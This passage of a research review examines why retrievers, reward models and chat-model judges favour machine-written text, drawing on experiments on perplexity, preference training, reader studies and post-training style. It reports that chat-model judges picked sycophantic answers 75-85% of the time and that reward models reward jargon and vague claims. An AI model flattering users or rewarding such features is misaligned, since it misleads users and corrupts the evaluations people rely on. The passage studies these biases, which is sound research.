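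Before training on MS MARCO, Contriever favored the human versions, with relative differences for the top result of +19.9% on SciFact and +17.7% on NQ320K. After training, it favored the machine versions, with differences of −25.5% and −22.6%. E5 favored machine text on SciFact and human text on NQ320K before training, and machine text on both afterward. With two versions of a third model, AugTriever, seven of the eight results favored machine text after training. But three of the eight had moved toward human text, so the training does not always strengthen a preference for machine text. The AugTriever results are weaker evidence, because the training made both versions far worse at finding the right passage.

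Huang and colleagues found the same general pattern in a larger test of 13 retrievers on 14 collections. The five retrievers trained specifically on relevance labels favored machine text on every collection, though not always significantly. SimCSE, trained without labels, favored human text on 13 of the 14 collections. After training on MS MARCO, it favored machine text on 13 and showed no preference on the other.

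They suggest that retrievers learn a shortcut from the labels. Passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO have lower perplexity and slightly more specific vocabulary than the rest of the collection, and machine versions differ from human ones in the same two ways. A retriever that learns to reward these features would also reward them in machine text. However, this comparison uses the rest of the collection as a stand-in for the passages that each retriever learned to reject, and some of those may be relevant but unmarked.

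Perplexity seems to be a small part of any such shortcut. Across about 57.6 million pairs of queries and documents, Huang and colleagues found correlations between perplexity and relevance score of −0.02 to −0.03, so perplexity accounts for at most about 0.1% of the variation in scores. Much of the variation in scores presumably comes from topic, so perplexity could still matter when two documents say the same thing.

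Xion and Nejdl tested that case by reattaching BERT's word-predicting component to the trained retrievers and measuring how predictable the human and machine versions of a passage were to each retriever. If low perplexity raised the score, the more predictable version should usually have scored higher. It did so about half the time or less, and 46.1% of the time for the MS MARCO version of Contriever on SciFact. Training may have changed the encoders so much that BERT's old component doesn't work properly on their vectors, which would make this test unreliable. But Wang and colleagues' theorem assumes that this has not happened, so either the test counts against perplexity or the theorem doesn't apply to these retrievers.

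The evidence for relevance training as a cause is stronger, because researchers changed the training of the same models and measured the result. Which kind of text a model favored also depended on the training text. Contriever favored human text (+96.4%) after Xion and Nejdl trained it on NQ320K's human passages, but favored machine text (−49.7%) after they trained it on machine versions of those passages.

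### When the task is to answer a question

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system finds documents and a chat model uses them to answer a question. This setup tests whether a preference for machine-written text persists when the model needs particular facts.

In *LLMs are Biased Evaluators But Not Biased for Retrieval Augmented Generation*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 70B rewrite 1,000 human passages from each of two collections, Natural Questions and MS MARCO. The models scored passages from 1 to 5 under two prompts. Under one, they rated a passage's quality, considering style and factual accuracy, without seeing a question. Under the other, they rated how suitable the passage was for answering a given question. The researchers also made false versions by replacing the correct answer with a wrong one. The table shows how much higher each model scored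 its own rewrites than accurate human passages.

| Judge and collection | Accurate rewrite, quality | Accurate rewrite, suitability | False rewrite, quality | False rewrite, suitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, Natural Questions | +0.13 | +0.07 | +0.09 | −0.27 |
| GPT-3.5, MS MARCO | +0.13 | +0.02 | +0.06 | −0.40 |
| Llama 2, Natural Questions | +0.24 | +0.56 | +0.17 | +0.41 |
| Llama 2, MS MARCO | +0.37 | +0.23 | +0.31 | 0.00 |

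When given a question to answer, GPT-3.5 no longer significantly favored its accurate rewrites over the human passages, and it scored its false rewrites below them. Llama 2's preference shrank on MS MARCO but grew on Natural Questions, so the paper's title is too broad to describe the scoring results.

The two models behaved more alike when they had to answer a question from two passages. Given an accurate human passage and their own false one, they followed the human passage between 67% and 81% of the time. But when both passages were false, each model chose its own over the human one about 65% of the time on Natural Questions. GPT-3.5 also favored machine passages written specifically to answer the question. In a small test where all the passages were accurate, it chose them 86% of the time on Natural Questions and 75% on MS MARCO. This fits Tan and colleagues' view that models favor machine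 passages partly because those passages closely match the question.

*On the impact of retrieved content representations in RAG pipelines* (Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues, 2026) tested four newer but fairly small models: Qwen 3.5 9B, Gemma 3 12B, Mistral Nemo 12B and Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers gave them 2,391 questions with five retrieved documents each, at least one of which contained the answer. They presented the same documents in 14 forms, including the original, paraphrases, summaries and extracts. They also measured how often the document known to contain the answer still contained it in each form.

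| Form of the documents | Answer survived | Qwen answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.6% | 81.3% |
| Paraphrased by Llama 3.3 70B | 99.2% | 81.2% |
| About half the words deleted | 98.5% | 79.0% |
| Short extracts chosen by keyword matching | 52.8% | 60.7% |

Paraphrasing by a language model made almost no difference. Deleting words left incoherent text that should be hard to predict, but this lowered Qwen's score by only about two points. Losing the answer lowered it far more. Gemma and Llama followed the same pattern, while Mistral Nemo did better with summaries for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Gemma and Llama also didn't do consistently better with documents rewritten by a larger model from their own family.

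Ross and colleagues conclude that the models don't prefer machine-written documents when these contain the answer as often as human-written ones. However, the five documents a model received were either all human-written or all machine-written, so it never had to choose between the two. The experiment shows that machine wording doesn't make a document more useful for finding a short answer, but a model could still favor machine wording when given a choice.

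The results make sense if a judgment depends on both content and style, and the task determines how much each matters. When the task is to answer a question about a date, the judgment depends on the date, however well the passage reads. When the task is only to rate a passage, style has more influence. Laurito and colleagues' product test resembles the second case, because both descriptions covered the same product and there was no correct choice.

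### From rankers to chat models

The retriever results show that a model can favor machine text without recognizing its own writing or being trained as an assistant. The preference also extends to text from different companies' models. Wang and colleagues tested six retrievers on SciFact passages rewritten by Llama 2, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Mistral. The retrievers favored the machine versions in 22 of the 24 combinations, although some of the differences were small.

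The mechanism may not apply to chat models. A retriever scores each document separately by comparing vectors, whereas a chat model choosing between texts reads both, along with its instructions, and then generates a verdict. Wang and colleagues' theorem doesn't address generated verdicts, and they say it also doesn't cover retrievers built on models that predict text from left to right, as chat models do. The theorem therefore can't supply what is missing from the evidence that Wataoka and colleagues gathered on chat models and perplexity.

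Training on relevance labels may lead retrievers to reward features that the passages marked relevant merely happen to share. Preference training also uses texts that someone has marked as better, so chat models could learn a similar shortcut. Testing this would require experiments on those models and their training data.

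## Human raters and reward models that favor assistant-like prose

Preference training could lead a language model to favor machine-written text if the raters who compare answers prefer the same kind of prose. The reward model would learn this preference from their choices, and the assistant would learn to write prose that the reward model scores highly.

### How a reward model learns from choices

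Training a reward model relies on a standard assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, about how the scores of two answers relate to a rater's choice between them:

P(rater picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and two points give 88%. For each pair of answers, training adjusts the reward model to raise the probability the formula gives to the rater's choice. If raters pick answers with bullet points over otherwise similar answers 73% of the time, the reward model should learn to score the bulleted answers about one point higher.

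Reward model training uses only the difference between the scores of two answers, so anything the answers have in common cancels out. This matters because language models usually wrote both answers. Suppose every answer in the training pairs is polite, and raters tend to pick the ones with more headings. The reward model learns to give higher scores for headings, but it learns nothing reliable about politeness because no pair includes a blunt answer.

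Suppose the same reward model scores a blunt answer that a person wrote in plain paragraphs. The answer loses points for lacking headings, and its bluntness could raise or lower the score. No rater compared an answer like this with a machine-written one, so the model extrapolates the score from raters' choices among machine-written answers.

A reward model could come to favor machine prose in two ways. Raters may like features that happen to be more common in machine prose, or the reward model may score human prose badly because it was trained on so little of it.

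### Typicality bias and what it does to an assistant

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favor familiar-sounding text even when it is no better than the alternative, which they call typicality bias. They cite people's liking for familiar things, as Stureborg and colleagues did, and findings in psychology that people tend to judge text that is easy to process as truer and better.

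A base model learns from an enormous amount of text, so Zhang and colleagues use the probability it gives an answer as a measure of how typical the answer is. They then split the reward into two parts:

reward = true quality + α × log *p*

Here *p* is the base model's probability for the whole answer, given the question, and α is the weight that raters give to typicality. If α is zero, they reward only quality. The full equation also has a noise term, but it depends only on the question and cancels out later.

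Developers then adjust the assistant to earn high rewards, minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with. The penalty keeps the assistant from drifting into strange text that happens to score well, and a number β sets its strength. If the starting model is the base model, a known result gives the best compromise between reward and penalty:

new probability ∝ *p* × exp(reward / β)

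The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Putting the two-part reward into this formula produces the factor exp((α/β) × log *p*), which is the same as *p* raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the *p* that is already there gives

new probability ∝ *p*^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Training still makes better answers more likely. But among equally good answers, it raises the base model's probabilities to a power greater than 1, which widens the gaps between them.

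For example, suppose the base model gives one of two equally good answers twice as often as the other. If α/β is 5, the power is 6, and odds of 2 to 1 become 2⁶ to 1, or 64 to 1. Between these two answers, the base model would give the more typical one 67% of the time, and the trained assistant would give it more than 98% of the time. With unbiased raters, α would be zero and the odds would stay at 2 to 1.

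This loss of variety occurs in practice. When Zhang and colleagues asked a model five times for a joke about cars, it gave the same joke about a flat tire each time. Other work also suggests that preference training is responsible. According to *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026), Liu found that imitation of example answers preserved variety and that preference training then reduced it. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that imitation can leave a model either less varied or more varied than its examples, depending on the model and the data.

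### How strong the bias is

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a public 2023 dataset in which raters scored answers separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with the same correctness score, and tested whether the more typical answer received the higher helpfulness score. They estimated α at 0.57 using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model to measure typicality, and at 0.65 using GLM 4.5, a Chinese base model. Both estimates had a standard error of 0.07, so the results are very unlikely to be due to chance. An answer one standard deviation more typical than its rival had about a 59% chance of getting the higher rating, instead of 50%.

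However, two equally correct answers can differ in quality. One may be clearer or more complete, and also easier for a base model to predict. Some of the estimated preference for typical text could therefore be a preference for good writing. The estimate could also partly reflect raters' preference for longer answers, because later tokens in a long answer have more context before them and are often easier to predict.

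The size of α also depends on the units. The derivation uses the log probability of the whole answer, but the estimates use the average per token. For a 200-token answer, a weight of 0.57 on the average equals a weight of 0.57/200, or about 0.003, on the total. If β is 0.1, putting 0.57 straight into the formula gives a power of 6.7, but the converted weight gives only 1.03, which barely changes odds of 2 to 1. Even for a 20-token joke, the power would be only about 1.3. The data therefore support the direction of the effect, but they don't show that typicality bias alone is strong enough to make an assistant repeat one joke.

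The derivation also assumes that preference training starts from the base model, but developers usually start from a model already trained to imitate example answers. The exponents then don't combine as neatly, though the raters' bias still pushes the assistant toward text to which the base model assigns high probability.

Zhang and colleagues also checked four other datasets with five smaller base models from Google, Alibaba and Meta. The preferred answer was the more likely one in 54% to 62% of pairs. This test didn't control for correctness, so better answers may account for some of the excess over 50%. In one of the datasets, UltraFeedback, GPT-4 chose the preferred answers, so that result isn't evidence about human raters.

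### What reward models add to the raters' taste

A text's probability doesn't show which of its features raters like. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) tested five features common in assistants' answers by exaggerating one at a time.

The researchers first had a language model rewrite an answer to add more of a feature, such as jargon. Rewriting can change other things too, so comparing the result with the original would be unfair. Instead, they had the model rewrite that version again to remove the feature, and compared the two rewrites. Any side effects of rewriting should then affect both about equally.

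There were 100 pairs for each feature. The questions used to test length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. Those for sycophancy stated an opinion that the answer could agree with, and those for vagueness were about language-processing research. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models, built on Google's Gemma 2 and Meta's Llama 3.1 and 3.2, scored the same pairs. The table shows how often the models' choices conflicted with the human majority.

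| Feature | What the exaggerated version contained | Conflict between reward models and people |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More words for the same content | Substantial |
| Structure | Lists in place of ordinary sentences | About 15% |
| Jargon | Unnecessary technical terms | More than 50% |
| Sycophancy | Praise for the user and agreement with their opinion | Substantial |
| Vagueness | Many broad claims in place of a few specific ones | More than 50% |

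The reward models disagreed with people least about lists, because people liked them too. The models chose the version with lists 89.5% of the time and the longer version 60.1% of the time. On vagueness and jargon, they disagreed with people more than half the time. Across all the features, they contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases. Three chat models acting as judges, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had similar faults. They chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

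All four reward models were trained on the same preference dataset, Skywork, so the researchers looked for the same biases in a sample of 2,500 of its pairs. When only one answer contained a list, the raters had picked it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one contained jargon.

A reward model can turn a slight preference of 54.4% into a near-certain choice. By the Bradley–Terry formula, that preference corresponds to a lead of about 0.18 points. This lead rarely decides which answer scores higher when the two differ in many ways, but it decides every time when they differ only in jargon. The percentages that Bharadwaj and colleagues report measure how often an answer scored higher, not by how much, so a very high percentage can come from a small bonus.

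The assistant's training also magnifies a small bonus. If β is 0.1, the factor exp(reward / β) in the earlier formula turns a bonus of 0.18 points into odds about six times higher. An assistant that was equally likely to give an answer with jargon or an otherwise equal one without it could end up using the jargon about 85% of the time.

The raters may not have liked the jargon itself. In the controlled pairs, which were meant to differ in only one feature, exaggerating that feature made people slightly less likely to choose an answer (an average correlation of −0.12 over the five features), but made reward models more likely to favor it (+0.36). In ordinary training pairs, an answer full of technical terms may also contain more knowledge, so raters could choose it for the knowledge while the reward model learns to give higher scores for the terms. Search rankers may have learned a similar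 shortcut from passages marked as relevant.

Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained reward models with additional pairs in which the exaggerated version was the losing answer. The models then disagreed with the human majority 32.5% of the time, down from 39.4%, and the average gap between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. This shows that training pairs can weaken the models' preference for exaggerated versions, but not that the original pairs created all of it.

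GPT-4o generated the answers in these tests, so they included no human prose. If machine text has more lists, jargon and vague claims than human text, these reward models should score it higher, but that is an inference. Researchers could test it directly by using several reward models to score Laurito and colleagues' human and machine product listings. If the machine versions scored higher, researchers could add lists, jargon and vague claims to the human listings and see how much of the gap disappeared.

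### Whether readers prefer machine prose

If reward models get their taste from raters, other people might share it. The clearest evidence that some do comes from research on fiction. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of American creative-writing programs and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to imitate 50 well-known authors in passages of up to 450 words. Then 28 trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated general readers compared human and machine passages without knowing which was which. The researchers published their hypotheses and methods in advance.

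The results are odds ratios, where a value above 1 favors the machine. Each ratio divides the odds of picking the machine passage by the odds of picking the human one, which makes preferences look stronger than they are. If readers pick the machine passage 57% of the time, the odds are 57 to 43 for the machine and 43 to 57 for the human, so the ratio is about 1.8. The table converts the ratios for writing quality back into approximate shares.

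| How the model learned the author's style | Readers | Odds ratio | Machine passage chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions and examples in the prompt | Trained writers | 0.13 | about 27% |
| Instructions and examples in the prompt | General readers | 1.82 | about 57% |
| Fine-tuning on the author's complete works | Trained writers | 1.87 | 58% |
| Fine-tuning on the author's complete works | General readers | 5.42 | 70% |

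General readers modestly preferred the ordinary machine passages, and trained writers strongly preferred the human ones. The general readers hardly agreed with one another about individual passages (0.08 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full agreement), while the trained writers agreed moderately (0.41). With enough votes, these individual differences average out, so even a slight shared preference affects a reward model's scores despite low agreement.

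The fine-tuned passages, which came only from GPT-4o, suggest that the trained writers objected to the assistant style rather than to machine writing itself. A machine-text detector flagged 97% of the ordinary machine passages but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the ordinary passages, trained writers were less likely to choose those the detector rated as more machine-like. Measurable features of style, mainly clichés, accounted for about 16% of that effect.

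General readers didn't mark down passages that the detector flagged, but they also liked machine writing without the assistant style. Their preference for machine writing rose from 57% to 70% after fine-tuning removed the signs of that style. They may therefore have liked the ordinary passages more for their clarity or smoothness than for an assistant's typical phrases.

Press reports in August 2026 described a larger short-story study that Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University published in *Judgment and Decision Making*. According to Digital Trends' *Study finds readers rate AI-written stories higher*, each participant rated one of six stories, three by a human and three by ChatGPT. Each story carried a label, sometimes false, naming its author as human or AI. Participants rated ChatGPT's stories as more absorbing and better written than the human's, and they rated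 both kinds higher when the label named a human author. The Star's *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI* (2026) reported that ChatGPT's stories with a human label received the highest ratings.

Arab 48's *القرّاء يفضّلون قصص "تشات جي بي تي" رغم تحيّزهم للكتّاب* (2026) reports 1,682 participants and describes two follow-up experiments with 905 people. Each person read a human story and a ChatGPT story on similar themes and tried to say which was which. They were right about 52% of the time in one experiment and 40% in the other, where they more often mistook the ChatGPT story for the human one. Weisberg suggested that readers may rate AI stories higher because they are easier to read, which fits the psychology behind typicality bias. But with only three stories on each side, one unusually good or bad story could have strongly influenced the ratings.

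Other results vary. *People Hate Stories They Think Were Written by AI* (University of Florida, 2024) described ChatGPT's stories as nearly as good as human ones but less engaging. *Do readers prefer AI-generated Italian short stories?* (Farrell, 2026) found a slight preference for two GPT-4o stories over one by the novelist Alberto Moravia, but had only 20 readers. The human raters in Tutone and colleagues' study rated machine stories only slightly higher. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) proposed that such conflicts come largely from real differences between readers. The gap between trained writers and general readers supports this.

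### How a mild human preference could become a strong model preference

A model's preference for machine-written text counts as bias only to the extent that it exceeds people's own preference. Raters' taste can therefore explain the bias only if training strengthens that taste or extends it to texts that people judge differently.

Training a reward model can strengthen raters' preference for a style, as the jargon example shows. People who prefer one style 57% of the time still choose the other 43% of the time, partly because they disagree with one another. A reward model that has learned the same preference scores the favored style about 0.28 points higher, so when two texts differ only in style, it always picks the same style. A model could therefore choose GPT-4's film summaries more often than people do, even if the people it learned from preferred such summaries only slightly.

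Strengthening a preference doesn't reverse it, so this can't account for the product listings, where human readers mostly rejected GPT-4's version. The raters' taste would have to come from a different kind of text. People asking a chatbot for advice may value a thorough and enthusiastic answer, while shoppers may dislike a listing in the same style. A reward model trained on chatbot answers could still score the listing highly, since hardly any of its training pairs would show that shoppers prefer plainer text. This explanation is plausible, but it relies on the reward model extrapolating from chatbot answers to listings, rather than on a taste that shoppers share.

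### What raters' taste predicts about other companies' text

A reward model scores an answer without information about who wrote it. If raters at two companies like the same features, both companies' reward models will reward those features, and both assistants will learn to produce them. Each reward model will then score the other company's assistant highly. So if an assistant keeps its reward model's preferences when it acts as a judge, it should favor the other assistant's text over human text about as much as it favors its own. This fits the product data, which showed almost no extra preference for a model's own text.

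Under this explanation, some models' prose could also appeal to every judge. If GPT-4's prose has more of the rewarded features than GPT-3.5's, every judge should choose it more often, whichever company made the judge. Laurito and colleagues found this pattern, which perplexity doesn't readily explain.

Some evidence suggests that raters' taste isn't specific to one vendor. HelpSteer's raters favored answers that were more typical under both Meta's and GLM's base models. Companies can also share preference data. Many of the leading open reward models were trained on the Skywork collection, including the Google- and Meta-based ones that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested. The largest companies keep most of their preference data private, so it is hard to know how similar their raters' choices are.

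The explanation would fail if companies with very different raters still produced judges with the same taste. Chakrabarty and colleagues' results suggest another way to test the explanation. Researchers could train one copy of a base model on the choices of general readers and a second copy on those of trained writers. If raters' taste is the cause, the second copy should have a much weaker preference for other companies' assistant prose.

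## Style learned in post-training as the judge's standard

An assistant's style has sources besides raters. The model also imitates example answers, and many recent models train on mathematics and programming tasks where a program checks the result and nobody rates the prose. The remaining explanation of the preference for machine text is that the training that teaches a model its style also teaches it a standard for judging text, which writing in that style meets. This explanation applies whatever the source of the style.

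This combines two claims:

1. Post-training changes the writer. The model's text shows certain features more often than its base model's text did.
2. Post-training changes the judge in the same direction. The model gives those features more credit than its base model did.

If both claims hold, the judge will favor any text with these features, including text by people and by other companies' models. But the second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a model that has learned to produce a style won't necessarily favor it when judging. Testing the second claim requires comparing the judge with its own base model, which may already have had the same preference.

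### The measured features of assistant prose

Linguists have counted many of these features. In *Do LLMs Write Like Humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2025) had six models continue 500-word human-written passages for another 500 words. According to *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025), which summarizes the results, the post-trained models used present participial clauses (such as "highlighting the need for care") two to five times as often as people did, and nominalizations (nouns made from other words, such as "implementation") 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o and its smaller version used "camaraderie" and "palpable" at more than 100 times the human rate.

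*Linguistic Characteristics of AI-Generated Text* (Terčon and Dobrovoljc, 2025) reviews 44 studies of this kind. They mostly describe machine text as formal, impersonal and heavy with nouns, with a smaller and more repetitive vocabulary than human text. However, 25 of the 44 used GPT-3.5, 40 covered English, and only nine tried more than one prompt, so the review mainly describes how one early chatbot wrote English.

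The review reports fewer adjectives in machine text, but *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found 33% more of them in machine-written essays, along with 14% more nouns and half as many pronouns. Where the adjectives appear in a sentence may explain part of the disagreement. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (Dentella, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-3.5 used many adjectives before nouns ("a significant challenge") but few after verbs ("the challenge is significant").

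Dentella and colleagues also compared student essays and Wikipedia entries with GPT-3.5's versions on the same topics. People used common words such as "the", "that" and "not" quite differently in the two genres. On the main measure of this difference, GPT-3.5's essays and entries were indistinguishable with one prompt and differed less than the human texts with another. A model that writes in much the same way for every purpose might also judge every genre by one standard. This is a conjecture, but it would help explain why models liked product listings that shoppers rejected.

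The style is also more visible in some genres than in others. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), a statistical model based on such features scored only 0.65 at separating human from machine scientific texts, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

### Recent models use phrases that people rarely write

Machine prose has a small vocabulary and stock phrases, but the newest models' prose is at best partly more familiar than human prose. Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, collected chats, coding sessions and school essays from nine recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K2.5. They checked how often the models' word sequences occur in human writing of roughly the same kind: film subtitles for the chats, a question-and-answer site for the coding sessions and student essays for the school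 essays. All nine models used more rare sequences than people did.

One of their examples is from a coding session in which Claude Opus 5 reported that every test "was verified red against the original". The wording occurs four times in that conversation. A phrase that is rare in human writing can therefore still be repetitive in a model's.

Post-training seems to be responsible. Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps the meaning but tends to replace unusual wording with common wording. The recent models' text lost many of its rare word pairs. Text by two older Llama models and by the base version of Olmo 3, an open model, changed little or not at all. Within the Olmo family, the loss was larger for the assistant than for the base model, and largest for the version trained to reason at length.

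Clark and colleagues suspect that training on mathematics and code encourages dense wording because the model is rewarded for correct results and has limited space to reach them. In a small experiment, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to turn structured data into sentences and subtracted points for length. Without a constraint keeping it close to its original behavior, the model left out the optional word "that" more than 98% of the time, whereas people include or omit it depending on context. The model also began to drop the word in constructions it hadn't practiced. This shows that post-training can teach a style that no rater chose, though not that the model would reward this style as a judge.

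The finding also complicates the perplexity explanation but doesn't refute it. Clark and colleagues counted word sequences in human text, but a judge that has learned the models' habits might easily predict "verified red". Still, if judges favor text by these models, the reason can't be that its phrasing is close to ordinary human usage. The trait may also be short-lived. Clark and colleagues compared Claude Opus 5 with the newer Claude Opus 5.5 on several features of difficult language in chats, coding sessions and essays, and Opus 5.5 scored lower in 19 of the 21 comparisons.

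### Two model families followed through their training

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, tested both claims on the same models. They used two families of open 7-billion-parameter models whose developers released a copy from each stage of training. OLMo-2 has four stages: the base model, imitation of example answers, preference training, and a final stage that adds tasks with checkable answers. Zephyr has three: the Mistral 7B base model, imitation, and preference training. In both families, preference training learns from ranked pairs of answers without a separate reward model.

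Each of the seven models wrote 20 very short stories for each of ten prompts, and the researchers removed 11 empty ones, leaving 1,389. They measured how predictable the stories were by calculating the average surprisal per token under the other family's base model, with the prompt in front of the story. For Zephyr's stories, average surprisal fell from 2.105 at the base stage to 1.581 after imitation, which is a drop in perplexity from about 8.2 to 4.9. The change in OLMo-2's stories was smaller, and in both families it came almost entirely from imitation, not from preference training.

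Nik Khah and Bahreini then used the models as judges. They showed each model two stories, followed by an unfinished sentence about which response was better, and compared the probabilities of "A" and "B" as the next token. They chose this method over asking for a written verdict because base models don't follow instructions reliably. They averaged the result over both orders of the stories. In a second version, the sentence was about which response was more creative.

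A judge that can't do the task still produces probabilities, so the researchers first tested every judge's competence. Each judge had to choose between a story and the same words in random order, and it passed if it chose the story in at least 80% of 60 pairs. Without this check, a base model that was guessing might look unbiased, and its first real judgments after training might look like a new bias.

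The table shows the judge's preference for predictability as a slope, which is the change in its probability of picking a story, in percentage points, when that story's surprisal rises by one unit per token. A negative slope means the judge favors predictable stories.

| Model and stage | Surprisal of its stories to an outside model | Its slope as a judge ("better") | Chose the real story ("better") | Chose the real story ("more creative") |
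|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 1.915 | −5.7 | 100% | 95% |
| OLMo-2, imitation | 9.2% lower | −4.8 | 97% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, preference training | 7.0% lower | −6.4 | 98% | 47% |
| OLMo-2, final | 7.7% lower | −6.9 | 98% | 48% |
| Zephyr, base | 2.105 | +2.4 | 97% | 88% |
| Zephyr, imitation | 24.9% lower | +2.3 | 88% | 13% |
| Zephyr, preference training | 24.0% lower | +7.6 | 98% | 40% |

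All seven judges passed the check when asked which story was better. When asked which was more creative, both base models passed and all five trained models failed. Most of the trained judges answered "A" regardless of the order. Zephyr's imitation-stage model chose the scrambled words 87% of the time, which suggests to the researchers that it treated "creative" as "unusual". The results for "better" are therefore more reliable, although a coding error made that prompt read "The more better response". The two judges that the researchers rechecked with the correct grammar still passed.

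### How far a judge's taste could have moved

In the main test, each judge compared 200 pairs of stories written by the other model family. The two stories in each pair came from different stages of training, and the analysis accounted for differences in length.

If training taught judges to reward the predictability it had taught them to produce, the slopes would start near zero or below it and become steadily more negative. OLMo-2's slope went from −5.7 for the base model to −6.9 for the final one. Paired stories differed in surprisal by 0.40 on average, so this change of 1.2 strengthens the preference for the more predictable story by about half a percentage point. Zephyr's slope moved the other way. By the researchers' best estimates, no trained judge's preference for the more predictable story grew by as much as one percentage point.

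Those estimates are imprecise because they rest on only ten prompts. Nik Khah and Bahreini therefore calculated the largest growth that the data don't rule out at 95% confidence. It was at most 2.7 points for an average pair and about 5 points for the pairs that differed most in surprisal. OLMo-2's base model already favored predictable stories by about 2.6 points, so that preference could have roughly doubled without the test detecting it.

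Even the upper bound is small compared with the general preference for machine text. If a human text has twice the perplexity of a machine text, their surprisal differs by 0.69. The highest bound for any judge was 6.9 points per unit, so training would have added less than 5 points to the preference for the machine text. For GPT-4's product listings, there were 53 points to explain. This calculation assumes that the slope stays the same outside the range tested, and the study included no human-written stories to confirm this.

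The slope measures predictability, not style, but the result also bears on style. Each pair matched a story by a less trained writer with one by a more trained writer, whose stories were usually more predictable. A judge that had come to favor the assistant style in general would therefore also have picked the predictable story more often, unless some other preference canceled this out. The researchers couldn't separate a preference for this style from a preference for predictability. When they added the difference in training stage to the analysis, the slopes of OLMo-2's judges from the last two stages changed from negative to slightly positive. A more direct measure would be whether the trained judges chose the later-stage story more often than the base judge did, which anyone could calculate from the public stories and verdicts.

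The judges may also have been too weak to show clear preferences about writing. Distinguishing a story from scrambled words is easy, and when one of two stories answered the wrong prompt, the same judges chose correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Some stories also stopped mid-sentence because the researchers had limited their length. Larger judges reading finished human and machine texts could behave differently.

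Post-training did change how story length affected the judges' choices, but it pushed the two model families in opposite directions. When the judges were asked which story was better, doubling a story's length raised the Zephyr base model's probability of picking it by about 5 points and the fully trained model's by about 12. OLMo-2's preference for shorter stories grew from about 5 points to 11.

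### Why a less predictable story is often a worse one

The cleanest test would be to give judges two equally good stories by the same writer that differ only in predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried three ways of producing such pairs with Zephyr's final model.

They first asked the model for a response with a probability below 10%, but its stories became no less predictable, perhaps because they became melodramatic. They then raised the temperature, which increased the average surprisal by 0.77. However, at least one of the resulting stories contradicted itself, with a map showing a river that, according to the next line, has not existed for centuries. Finally, they selected ordinary stories that happened to differ in predictability, and some of the less predictable ones also had broken logic.

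The two researchers read eight pairs of stories, four from the second method and four from the third, without knowing which story was which. They preferred the more predictable story in six pairs. All eight pairs then failed the researchers' quality threshold, so no judge saw them. Eight pairs and two readers are too few for firm conclusions, but the result suggests that a judge that gives high-perplexity text lower scores may be penalizing incoherence.

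The same caution applies to Tutone and colleagues, who conclude that model judges prefer the style of machine stories to the unpredictability of human ones. The judge and the human raters differed most on novelty. The judge gave machine stories 4.90 out of 5 and human stories 4.20, while human raters gave them 3.18 and 3.03, respectively. The judge's scores also fell as perplexity rose on all eleven qualities, including surprise and originality, where one might expect the opposite. But human raters also scored stories with high perplexity slightly lower, particularly on effectiveness and elaboration.

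Another result points to style, or at least to something near the surface of the text. Human raters who called a story creative usually also found it novel, original and surprising. The judge's creativity scores correlated most strongly with its elaboration scores and were unrelated to its surprise scores, so it seems to have treated detailed stories as creative ones. However, Tutone and colleagues compared existing stories without altering them, so their data can't show which feature raised the scores.

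### Changing the style and keeping the answer

Experiments that rewrite a text can test style more directly. *Beyond the Surface* measured own-model preference as the difference between how often a judge chose its own answer and how often a panel of other models chose that answer. It then used DeepSeek-V3 to rewrite both answers in the same style, either "attractive" or "humorous", and measured the preference again.

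| Judge | Compared with | New style | Before rewriting | After rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | Llama 3.1 8B, base | Attractive | 3.3 points | 1.4 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | Llama 3.1 70B, base | Attractive | 18.7 points | 7.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 72B, post-trained | Qwen2.5 7B, post-trained | Humorous | 2.0 points | 1.2 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B, post-trained | Qwen2.5 72B, post-trained | Humorous | 8.4 points | 5.9 points |

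Rewriting reduced the preference by 30% to 61%. The researchers compared numerical representations of the texts before and after, and found that the meaning had changed little. They conclude that style accounts for only part of own-model preference.

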